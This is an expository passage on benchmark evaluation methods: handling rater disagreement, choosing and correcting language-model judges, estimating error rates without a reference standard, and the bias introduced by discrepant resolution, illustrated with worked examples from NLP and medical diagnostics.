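- **Accepted set:** 1 if the answer is in the set A of accepted labels, otherwise 0. One way to build A is to include every label that at least 20% of raters chose.
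- **Overlap:** 1 − ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|. The subtracted term is the total variation distance between the two distributions.
- **Cross-entropy:** −Σ p(y) ln q(y), where lower is better.

| System's output | Majority | Accepted set | Overlap | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False", with certainty | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | infinite |
| "False" at 90%, "true" at 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| "True", with certainty | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | infinite |
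| "True" at 60%, "false" at 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Majority scoring and accepted-set scoring both take the system's more probable label as its answer. "False" is wrong under majority scoring and correct under accepted-set scoring. Under the overlap rule, a system that answers "False" with certainty earns 0.4, the share of raters who chose "False". Only a system that reproduces the 60–40 split scores 1 under that rule.

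Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend cross-entropy. The lowest possible cross-entropy on this item is 0.67 because the raters are divided, and subtracting that value gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the system that is 90% sure of "false", the KL divergence is 1.42 − 0.67 = 0.75. Cross-entropy penalizes certainty heavily, and a system that gives no probability to a label that even one rater chose gets an infinite penalty.

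Majority scoring looks especially arbitrary if the panel changes. If 60% of all possible raters would choose "true", a new panel of ten would produce a majority for "false" about 17% of the time and a tie about 20% of the time. A system could gain or lose the mark while giving the same answer to the same statement.

The distribution also has a problem, because it describes a particular group of people. Guerdan and colleagues point out that it is a sensible target only if the raters resemble the system's eventual users and label without error. American and Dutch panels would give different distributions for "Cheesehead". And if six of ten raters believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a system would score best by giving that falsehood a probability of 60%.

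If the answer key includes a third label, such as "unclear", systems don't have to predict a vote. When the key marks the tomato statement "unclear", only that answer earns the mark. This tests whether a system notices the ambiguity, but it penalizes classifiers that can only answer "true" or "false". In the running example, such a classifier that gets 432 of the 450 clear items right scores 432/500, or 86.4%, whatever it answers on the other 50.

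People often apply such a label inconsistently, as the splits over "neither" in CommonClaim showed. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos offered raters "ambiguous" as a separate label for 1,501 claims, most of which they selected because earlier raters had disagreed about them. The original label was "ambiguous" for only 403, or 27%. Raters also found it hard to separate "ambiguous" from "unsubstantiated", the label for claims that the evidence doesn't address. Someone who sees only one reading has no reason to choose "ambiguous", so a third label will miss items whose second reading is easy to overlook.

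### Fact-checking with ambiguous evidence

AMBIFC, the fact-checking collection that contains the skunk claim, stores every label for 51,369 items, made by pairing 10,722 claims with passages. One claim is that recording a conversation is illegal in Illinois. The passage is about secret recording, so some raters thought it refuted the claim, since open recording is legal, and others thought it left the matter undecided.

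Glockner and colleagues let raters flag their own doubts and put every item that anyone flagged into an "uncertain" group. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of raters. Among items with at least five labels, alpha was 0.55 in the "certain" group and 0.21 in the "uncertain" one. If the key stored one combined label per item, it would match 93.4% of the individual labels in the certain group's test set but only 66.9% in the uncertain group's. A model that reproduced this key perfectly would therefore contradict about a third of the individual labels in the uncertain group.

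Raters also marked which sentences they had relied on, and their choices suggest that many of these splits are real differences of interpretation. For a subset of disputed items, alpha for these choices was 0.26 among all raters of an item but 0.57 among raters who had reached the same verdict. People who read a claim differently would look to different sentences, which would produce this pattern, but random slips in the verdict would not.

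Training on the full distribution also helped. A model trained to predict one label had an average overlap of 0.77 with the raters' distribution, and the same kind of model trained on the distribution reached 0.83. Always predicting the average distribution scored about 0.60. In another comparison, adding the uncertain items to the training data raised overlap on uncertain items from 0.64 to 0.75 and lowered it slightly on the certain items, from 0.93 to 0.91. The gains are moderate and partly expected, because the models did best on the measures closest to what they were trained for.

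### Choosing a model judge

Many tests now use a language model as a judge to rate another system's answers for qualities such as fluency or toxicity. To choose a judge, testers usually compare each candidate's ratings with a single label per item from human raters. But the raters often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses.

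In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how items with more than one acceptable answer affect the choice of judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual comparison with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with ratings that recorded every acceptable answer.

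An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, used eight models and describes how the failure arises. The researchers asked each model to rate every item ten times in each of two formats, once choosing a single answer and once ticking all the reasonable ones. From this they estimated a quantity β:

β = P(positive answer is acceptable | rater chose the negative answer)

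In the tomato example, with "true" as the positive answer, a β of 0.5 means that two of the four people who chose "false" would also have accepted "true", which raises support for "true" from 60% to 80%. On one task about fluency, the models' β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so models given the same instruction handled ambiguous items very differently. Two judges can find the same answers acceptable and still choose different ones when each has to pick only one.

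The researchers then tested how well the judges could decide which outputs to block and estimate how many outputs had a given property. On the fluency task, one common comparison of distributions favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many outputs were fluent. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error. The models are old, but newer judges also have to resolve doubtful cases.

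The figure of 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumed value of β for the human raters. Guerdan and colleagues didn't know the true value because the datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so they tried a range based on what they had measured in the models. At low values, choosing a judge by the KL divergence from the human votes to the judge's answers worked nearly as well as their own method. The gap became noticeable only when β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The study shows that forced choices can badly mislead a tester, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

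They advise testers to write instructions that settle doubtful cases where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, raters should tick every acceptable answer. If a tester already has a large set of forced choices, about 100 additional ratings in both formats are enough to estimate β, and in the experiments this worked almost as well as having complete data.

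### Rater mistakes, cost and generous keys

One objection is that a key that stores every label also stores every mistake. Glockner and colleagues found that 3.2% of the annotation tasks they reviewed broke the guidelines rather than reflecting a difference of opinion. That rate is far too low to explain why a third of the labels in the uncertain group differ from the combined label, though the reviewers had to use their own judgment about what counted as an opinion.

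Even rare mistakes matter when there are few raters. Suppose each rater has a 3.2% chance of mislabelling a clear true-or-false item, and the tester accepts any label that at least 20% of raters chose. With five raters, one mistake is enough to add a wrong answer to the accepted set, and this will happen to about 15% of clear items. With ten raters it takes two mistakes, and the figure falls to about 4%. With fifteen it is about 1%.

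Test makers can also remove careless raters. Aroyo and Welty look for people who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't agree with any smaller like-minded group. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective. They exclude the least clear sentences from this calculation so that raters aren't penalised for getting a bad batch. Such checks catch people who click at random, but not a misconception that many raters share. Counting labels isn't enough to distinguish such a misconception from a legitimate second reading.

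Collecting many ratings per item also costs money. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers stabilized at 15 to 20 people per sentence. At the 1.5 cents per judgement that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid, 15 ratings for each of 1,000 items would cost $225. Glockner and colleagues aimed to pay $22 an hour, which would bring the cost to $5,500 if each judgement took a minute. A well-funded project could afford that for 1,000 items, but not the same rate for hundreds of thousands.

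Glockner and colleagues saved money by starting with two raters per passage and adding three more unless both had labelled it neutral. The risk is that two raters agree by chance on an item that would divide a larger group. The researchers estimated that two neutral labels would wrongly suggest complete agreement in 0.9% of cases overall, but in up to 20.9% of cases among the uncertain items, which most need the extra raters.

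Language models are much cheaper than people, but they are not yet a good substitute for a varied human panel. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items in a safety dataset, and it cites earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did. A distribution built from models' labels would therefore tend to understate human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that, in recent research, disagreement among models partly matches disagreement among people. A more promising approach is to have several models label every item and send the ones they disagree on to a larger human panel.

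The objection that worries supporters of cleaning most is that a generous key can excuse a weak system. If a fraction u of true-or-false items accept either answer, then:

accepted-set score = (1 − u) × accuracy on clear items + u

When the share of items with two accepted answers, u, is 0.1, a system that guesses scores 55% and one with 96% accuracy on the clear items scores 96.4%. When u is 0.5, they score 75% and 98%. Both systems get full marks on the items with two accepted answers, so the gap between them shrinks from 46 points on the clear items to 23 on the whole test. An accepted set is fairer than a single label, but it can't test anything on an item where it accepts every possible answer. Distribution scoring still separates systems on such items, provided the tester cares about predicting how people divide.

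One way to limit the damage is to report results separately by how much the human labellers agreed. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, 2026) did this for models that classify social media content. Larger models tended to do best where the labellers agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized models where the labellers disagreed. A single average, or a test with the disputed items removed, would have hidden this difference.

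But storing the disagreement doesn't always change the result. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on a larger set of labels from a language model. Training on the model's labels gave better results for the same three of four classifier types, whether the classifiers were scored against majority votes or against estimates that took the raters' disagreement into account.

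## The view that the score should be corrected instead of the items

Repairing thousands of items takes a lot of work, and so does collecting many labels for each one. An easier proposal is to leave the items and the key alone, find out how often the key is wrong, and calculate a corrected score. Because the test doesn't change, testers can also correct scores they published years ago.

### Undoing a known error rate

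In the running example, 50 of the 500 items labelled true are false, and a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 96% has a measured sensitivity of 86.8%. Rearranging the formula for apparent sensitivity recovers the true figure:

sensitivity = (apparent sensitivity − q × (1 − specificity)) / (1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and a specificity of 0.96, this is (0.868 − 0.004) / 0.9 = 0.96.

If a share r of the items labelled false are also wrong, the measured specificity is distorted too. Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives a way round this, because wrong labels shrink it by a known factor:

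true index = apparent index / (1 − q − r)

sensitivity = apparent sensitivity + q × true index

If q and r are both 0.1 and both measured scores are 86.8%, the apparent index is 0.736 and the true index is 0.736 / 0.8 = 0.92. The sensitivity is then 0.868 + 0.092 = 0.96.

Accuracy has a simpler formula if the key is equally likely to be wrong about any item, because each wrong entry just reverses the mark. If the key's error rate is e, then:

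true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

A measured accuracy of 86.8% with e = 0.1 gives 0.768 / 0.8 = 0.96.

The accuracy of these formulas depends on the error rates put into them. Sherwin applies equivalent formulas to a medical example under two assumptions. If the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the new test's corrected specificity is 86%. If the reference standard has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same data give 101.5%, which Sherwin reports as 1.00. A result above 100% is a warning that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

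### Uncertainty about the error rate

The table shows how a measured accuracy of 86.8% changes with the assumed value of e.

| Assumed error rate of the key | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90.9% |
| 8% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 96.0% |
| 12% | 98.4% |
| 15% | 102.6% |

Near e = 0.1, each extra point of assumed error adds a little over a point to the result.

Testers usually estimate e by checking a random sample of items, including ones where the system matched the key. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and a check of 200 finds 20 wrong labels. The measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.1 points. Dividing by 1 − 2e widens this to ±2.6, even if e is known to be exactly 0.1. Allowing for the uncertainty in e widens it to about ±5.5, so the corrected accuracy is between 90.5% and 100%.

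The tester could instead ignore the other 800 items and score the system on the 200 checked ones. At a true accuracy of 96%, the margin would be about ±2.7 points, half the margin after the correction.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when correcting the score gives a more precise estimate than using the checked items alone. They study language models that mark other models' answers, and they assume the judge can mark an almost unlimited number. By their formula, correcting the score from a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity is more precise only if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 85%, the correction is never more precise. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer,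 was good enough to beat human labels alone.

Another method, PPI++, combines the two sources. It starts from the score on the checked items and adjusts it slightly if those items seem unusually hard or easy:

estimate = true score on checked items + λ × (measured score on the whole test − measured score on checked items)

The weight λ depends on how well the key predicts the truth. Suppose the system is right on 96% of the checked items but matches the key on 85% of them and on 86.8% of the whole test. The best λ is then about 0.27, which gives an estimated accuracy of 96.5%. If the key is uninformative, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the checked items.

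### When the errors are related

The correction also assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to errors in the answer key. A classifier that shares all 50 of the generator's mistakes has a measured sensitivity of 96.4%, which the formula turns into (0.964 − 0.004) / 0.9, or 106.7%. With the milder correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found between models, the measured sensitivity was about 88.2%, which the formula corrects to about 97.6%. This is 1.6 points too high.

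The same impossible 106.7% appears if the 50 items are ambiguous and the classifier accepts all of them, even though none of those answers is a clear mistake. The formula counts each of the 50 as an item with a right answer and an incorrect key. Lee and colleagues state that they assume human disagreement is either absent or resolved in advance by a fixed procedure.

### Correcting the scores that model judges give

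For a model judge, the usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (raw score + judge's specificity − 1) / (judge's sensitivity + judge's specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right 40% of the time gets a raw score of 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The raw scores overstate the weak system's accuracy, understate the strong one's, and shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 30. Applying the formula to the raw scores recovers the true figures of 40% and 90%.

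Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The correction divides by the judge's Youden index, so a poor judge greatly magnifies any error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can cause serious errors when testers reuse one estimate of the judge's accuracy for two systems. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden index of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

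| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the mistake larger, and the true value fell well outside its interval. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but tripled the size of the lead. Fiedler recommends that testers report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and index for each system, and make weaker claims when the index is low or differs between systems.

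### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

When nobody has a trusted sample, latent class models can estimate the accuracy of several imperfect judges from how often they agree, treating the right answer as unobserved (latent). Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an influential version for errors in patient records. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate each judge's error rates. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

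A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, make independent errors and are equally accurate on true and false statements. If a and b are the accuracies of A and B, then:

2 × (agreement between A and B) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 86% of the statements, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The left-hand side is then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so A is 95% accurate. The same steps give 90% for B and 80% for C, without anyone having to know whether any of the statements is true.

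Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough to estimate their error rates if they label two groups of items with different shares of true statements. Each judge must be equally accurate in both groups, and the judges' errors must be independent, as *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains. In a machine-generated test, the groups could be the items that the generator wrote as true and those it wrote as false. However, test makers often ask for plausible falsehoods, so judges may well be less accurate on the items written as false.

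Independence here means conditional independence. Once someone knows whether a statement is true, one judge's answer doesn't help them predict another's. If A and B are both 90% accurate but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every item. With an independent C at 80%, the calculation above estimates that A and B are 100% accurate and C only 74%, because it counts the shared mistakes as correct answers and counts C as wrong whenever it disagrees with A and B.

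Medical researchers know this problem well. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* doesn't assume that two laboratory tests are independent, because both measure the same biological process. Researchers usually add terms to the model for this dependence, but Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* that models with different dependence terms can fit the data equally well and still give different estimates of the tests' accuracy.

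### Why language models make poor independent judges

Language models share training text, synthetic data and tuning methods, so Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) drop the independence assumption in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They prove that without outside information about the judges' accuracy, a panel's answers are compatible with any share of true items from 0% to 100%.

Even rough information about accuracy narrows the range of possible rates a lot. In their example, GPT-4 marked 56.2% of a set of responses as toxic. If it correctly marks at least 79.5% of toxic responses, at most 0.562 / 0.795, or 70.7%, of the set can be toxic. If it correctly marks at least 87.1% of harmless responses, at least 49.7% must be toxic. The experts marked 65% as toxic. Testers could use the same method to bound q, the share of items labelled true that are false.

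Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel really has. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is roughly:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a majority vote at 72.0%.

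Kohli's reference standard was the majority vote of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers to unclear items. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Models also share errors on questions with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

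*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges can also agree with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training or unstated conventions in the labels could explain this, but the data couldn't separate the two.

Vague items violate a different assumption of Dawid and Skene's model, that every item belongs to one of a fixed number of classes. "Leeds is a large city", for example, is true to some degree. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is a matter of degree, the estimates settle on the class model that fits best. This is still the wrong kind of model, and collecting more items doesn't fix that.

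### Score ceilings from agreement

A tester who can't correct a score precisely can still estimate how high a perfect system would score. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) does this for software that listens to Tamil phone calls and decides at each pause whether the speaker has finished. The dataset includes two sources of evidence for each label, and a person listened to a sample of 197 clips without seeing the labels.

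| Evidence for the label | Share of test | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 62.3% | 99.3% |
| Sources disagree | 37.7% | 93.5% |

The weighted average is 0.623 × 0.993 + 0.377 × 0.935, or 97.1%. A perfect system would score about this. The best detector scored 86.1%, so most of its measured errors were real mistakes rather than the result of wrong labels. If its errors are unrelated to the labeller's, the formula for accuracy, with e = 0.029, raises its score only to about 88.4%.

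The ceiling is uncertain because it rests on only about five disagreements. The labeller, a Gemini model, matched the listener on 97.5% of the 197 clips, and with so small a sample, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The detector was also trained on the same model's labels, so it may have learned some of that model's mistakes, which would let it score above the ceiling.

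The error rate also depends on which question the key is supposed to answer. An earlier set of labels came from a rule based on the transcripts, and its "unfinished" labels matched the listener's judgment on only 44.4% of the clips checked. The listener judged whether the utterance was complete, while the rule came closer to measuring whether the speaker meant to continue. When someone finishes one sentence and starts another, "unfinished" is wrong for the first question and right for the second.

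### Why experts and random labellers can look alike

When experts disagree about an item, even a good system will often fail to match the key. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a coin toss. Suppose the key records the majority view of a panel, and another expert agrees with the majority with probability p. That expert's expected accuracy is p. On 100 items with p = 0.9, the expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80. With p = 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. Guessing on two-way questions gives an expected score of 50%, so as p approaches 0.5, the expert's scores become indistinguishable from a guesser's.

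Chest X-rays show the same effect. Five radiologists set the answer key for 500 X-rays, and Elangovan and colleagues compared it with the answers of three other radiologists and several models. The results below are for whether an X-ray shows a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
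| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

A tester who saw only the 3–2 cases would find a 5-point gap, which could easily be chance with 50 images. On the unanimous cases, the gap is 26 points. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement whenever experts score poorly. They would also count an adjudicator's label as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have disagreed.

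Some of their other comparisons are less reliable. Gemini 3 also did much worse than the radiologists at spotting enlarged hearts on unanimous X-rays, but the measure used depends heavily on the positive cases, and only about 6 of those 162 X-rays showed the condition.

An item can also have a right answer when the vote on it is split. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, the patient still either has it or doesn't, and a later test might show which. Elangovan and colleagues write that a coin flip can't be wrong in this case because it will match one of the doctors. The coin-toss model describes how well someone matches a panel, which is the same as being right only if the panel defines the answer.

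Correcting the score doesn't help much on such items. If the key is right on only 60% of them, its error rate e is 0.4, and the correction, which divides by 1 − 2e, multiplies sampling error by five. Gemini 3 scored 62% on 50 X-rays, and at that error rate the correction would widen the score's margin of error from about ±13 points to about ±67.

### Reporting an upper and a lower score

The simplest way to account for doubtful items is to report two scores. The lower score counts every doubtful item as wrong, and the upper score counts every one as right. In the running example, which has 50 doubtful items, a classifier that gets 432 of the 450 clear items right has scores of 86.4% and 96.4%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a medical method that similarly gives upper and lower values for sensitivity and specificity.

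These two scores can be calculated without knowing the error rate or assuming that errors are independent, and they work even if the doubtful items have no right answer. But someone still has to decide which items are doubtful, and a wrong key that nobody suspects will distort both scores.

It can be clear which of two systems is better even when their ranges overlap. If a second classifier gets 420 of the clear items right, its range is 84.0% to 94.0%, and the first classifier leads by 12 on those items. If the two give the same answer to 42 of the doubtful items, those items affect both scores equally, whichever answers are correct. The other 8 can change the lead by at most 8 in either direction, so the first classifier is ahead by 4 to 20 items, or 0.8 to 4 points, however the doubtful items are resolved.

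The range is always as wide as the share of doubtful items. For TamilEOT, treating every disputed label as doubtful would give a range of almost 38 points, although the listening check suggests that 93.5% of those labels are right. In such a case, the corrected score is more informative if the tester also reports how few clips it is based on.

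## Whether reviewing only the model's errors inflates its score

These corrections all require someone to read items, and most teams start with the items their own model got "wrong". Suppose a team reads its classifier's apparent false negatives, decides that many of the statements are false or ambiguous, and moves them to the true negatives. Nobody reads the items on which the classifier and the key agree, so the review never reclassifies a correct answer as an error and can only raise the score.

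Whether the higher score is too high depends on how many items the classifier and the key both get wrong. In the running example, 50 of the 500 items labelled true are false, and the classifier wrongly rejects 18 of the other 450. The table varies how many of the 50 false items the classifier rejects, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

| False statements rejected (of 50) | Score on the original key | Score after reviewing errors | True accuracy |
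|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 86.8% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| 25 | 91.4% | 96.4% | 91.4% |
| 0 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 86.4% |

The reviewed score is the same in every row because only the 18 real misses still count as errors. In the first row, the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, and the review brings its score very close to the true one. In the second, the classifier shares half of the generator's mistakes. Its original score happened to be right, and the review makes it 5 points too high. In the third, it shares all 50 mistakes, so the reviewers find nothing to change and the score stays 10 points too high.

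If reviewers make no errors and each item has two possible answers, the reviewed score exceeds the true accuracy by the share of items on which the model and the answer key are both wrong.

If the 50 items are ambiguous, the review can determine which of two systems scores higher. Systems A and B from the earlier comparison do equally well on the clear items, but System A rejects 48 of the ambiguous ones and System B accepts all 50, so on the original key System B scores 96.4% and System A scores 86.8%. If System A's developers review its errors and relabel those 48 items as false, the two scores swap. If they instead accept either "true" or "false" for those items, both systems score 96.4%.

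### Discrepant resolution in medicine

Medical researchers have argued since the 1990s about this practice, which they call discrepant resolution. Researchers using it re-check only the cases where a new test and the existing one disagree, then change the existing result if the re-check contradicts it.

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, describe how the practice arose in testing for chlamydia, a common bacterial infection. The traditional test, cell culture, almost never finds an infection that isn't there but misses some real ones. Newer tests, including ones that amplify DNA, detected many of the infections that culture missed, but these were counted as false positives when the tests were compared with culture. Using a third test, called the resolver, on specimens where culture and the new test disagreed was a cheap way to give the new tests credit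 for these infections.

Researchers were using discrepant analysis by 1984, but Hadgu raised the first concerns about it in 1996, in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*. Hadgu argued that the method makes sensitivity and specificity look too high, even if the resolver is perfect. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) also found that the bias is usually upward. Its size depends on how accurate all three tests are and how many specimens are abnormal.

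Defenders replied that specificity estimates from discrepant resolution were typically less biased than those from culture, and close to the truth. Alonzo and Pepe cite work by Green and colleagues that found the resolved estimates were less biased in some situations, although an imperfect resolver could also increase the bias. Hadgu rejected the defence in a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, using a published example to show a clinically important overestimate. Hadgu also argued that the method breaks the basic principle that the new test should have no part in determining who has the disease.

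The defenders were right that the method doesn't always make an estimate worse. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that either the original or the resolved estimate can be closer to the truth. For overall accuracy with a perfect resolver, algebra shows that the resolved score is closer only if the resolver sides with the new test in more than twice as many cases as the two original tests both get wrong. Finding the number of shared errors requires re-checking some of the cases on which the two tests agree.

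Real data show how much a few of those cases can matter. Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed a study that compared a new chlamydia test with culture in 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The study used PCR, a DNA-based test, as the resolver. They also scored the new test against a composite standard, which counts a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive.

| Standard | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
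|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 20/23 = 87.0% | 294/301 = 97.7% |
| Discrepant resolution | 24/26 = 92.3% | 295/298 = 99.0% |
| Culture or PCR | 24/29 = 82.8% | 292/295 = 99.0% |

The new test and culture agreed that 294 people were uninfected, but PCR found an infection in 2 of them. Counting those 2 as infected lowers the resolved sensitivity from 92.3% to 85.7%. The rest of the drop comes from one person who tested positive by culture but negative by PCR, and whom the composite standard counts as infected. If PCR had found 9 infections among the 294, or about 3%, sensitivity would have been 66.7%. Specificity is the same under both methods, which fits what the defenders said.

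Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists typically advise against re-checking only the disputed cases, a practice called discrepant resolution, but laboratories still do it. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023) compared a test for eight sexually transmitted infections with earlier results. The new test disagreed with those results on 53 of 313 specimens, and the researchers re-tested 52 of the 53. For chlamydia, the new test was negative for 16 of the 44 specimens recorded as positive, and the re-test agreed with it on 6. The published sensitivity of 34/44, or 77%, appears to count those 6 as correct. Counting them as errors would give 28/44, or 64%.

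### The FDA's example of 220 subjects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) in which a new test and an imperfect comparison method each classify 220 subjects. The last two columns show who really has the condition, which researchers wouldn't normally know.

| New test | Comparison method | Subjects | Condition present | Condition absent |
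|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two methods agree on 211 of 220 subjects, or 95.9%. In discrepant resolution, researchers send the other 9 to a resolver, which in this example is always right. It agrees with the new test on 8 of them. The researchers change those 8 results, and agreement rises to 219 subjects, or 99.5%.

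| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 40/44 = 90.9% | 171/176 = 97.2% | 211/220 = 95.9% |
| After discrepant resolution | 45/46 = 97.8% | 174/174 = 100% | 219/220 = 99.5% |
| Truth | 44/51 = 86.3% | 168/169 = 99.4% | 212/220 = 96.4% |

Three of the 8 subjects move from apparent false negative to true negative, like the statements that the team relabelled. Moving these three alone raises sensitivity from 40/44 to 40/41, or 97.6%, and the other five changes add only 0.2 points.

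All 8 changes are correct, and they raise the number of subjects with correct comparison results from 205 to 213. But the sensitivity estimate moves further from the true value, because the new test misses 7 people with the condition and the revised table shows only 1 of them. The comparison method also missed the other 6, so nobody re-tested them. Correcting an answer key can therefore make the estimated score less accurate for the system that helped to correct it.

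The FDA notes that apparent agreement would improve even if researchers resolved disputes by flipping a coin. Here, coin flips would resolve an average of 4.5 of the 9 disputed subjects in the new test's favor, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98.0%. A higher score is therefore not evidence that the reviewers judged well.

Under the guidance, which is not binding, researchers should not calculate sensitivity, specificity or agreement from results changed by discrepant resolution. They can report the resolver's results in a separate table beside the original one. To get unbiased estimates, they must use a resolver that qualifies as a reference standard and apply it to at least some of the subjects on whom the two methods agree. Repeating either original test on the disputed subjects provides no useful information about performance.

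The FDA also advises against discarding equivocal results, where the new test itself gives no clear answer, because discarding them is likely to bias the estimates. One option is to calculate the scores twice, counting the equivocal results first as positive and then as negative. This is like reporting an upper and a lower score for doubtful items, except that the unclear answer is the test's rather than the key's.

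### Audit-then-Score

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, make the best recent case for reviewing disagreements. They study claims from long research reports written by AI systems, where checking a single claim can take an expert hours. Reviewing everything repeatedly would be impractical, so their procedure, Audit-then-Score, concentrates on disputed claims:

1. A model, called the challenger, checks every claim in the test.
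2. If its verdict differs from the stored one, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares this evidence with the stored reasons and accepts the change if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into the key, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

This is close to discrepant resolution, but Huang and colleagues added a check that the medical studies usually lacked. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test. They made 120 of these by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect. The other 23 were narrow claims they had checked against the cited source.

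The experts were PhD students who had published in the relevant field, and the reports answered research questions the experts had written themselves. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then audited three increasingly strong challengers, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

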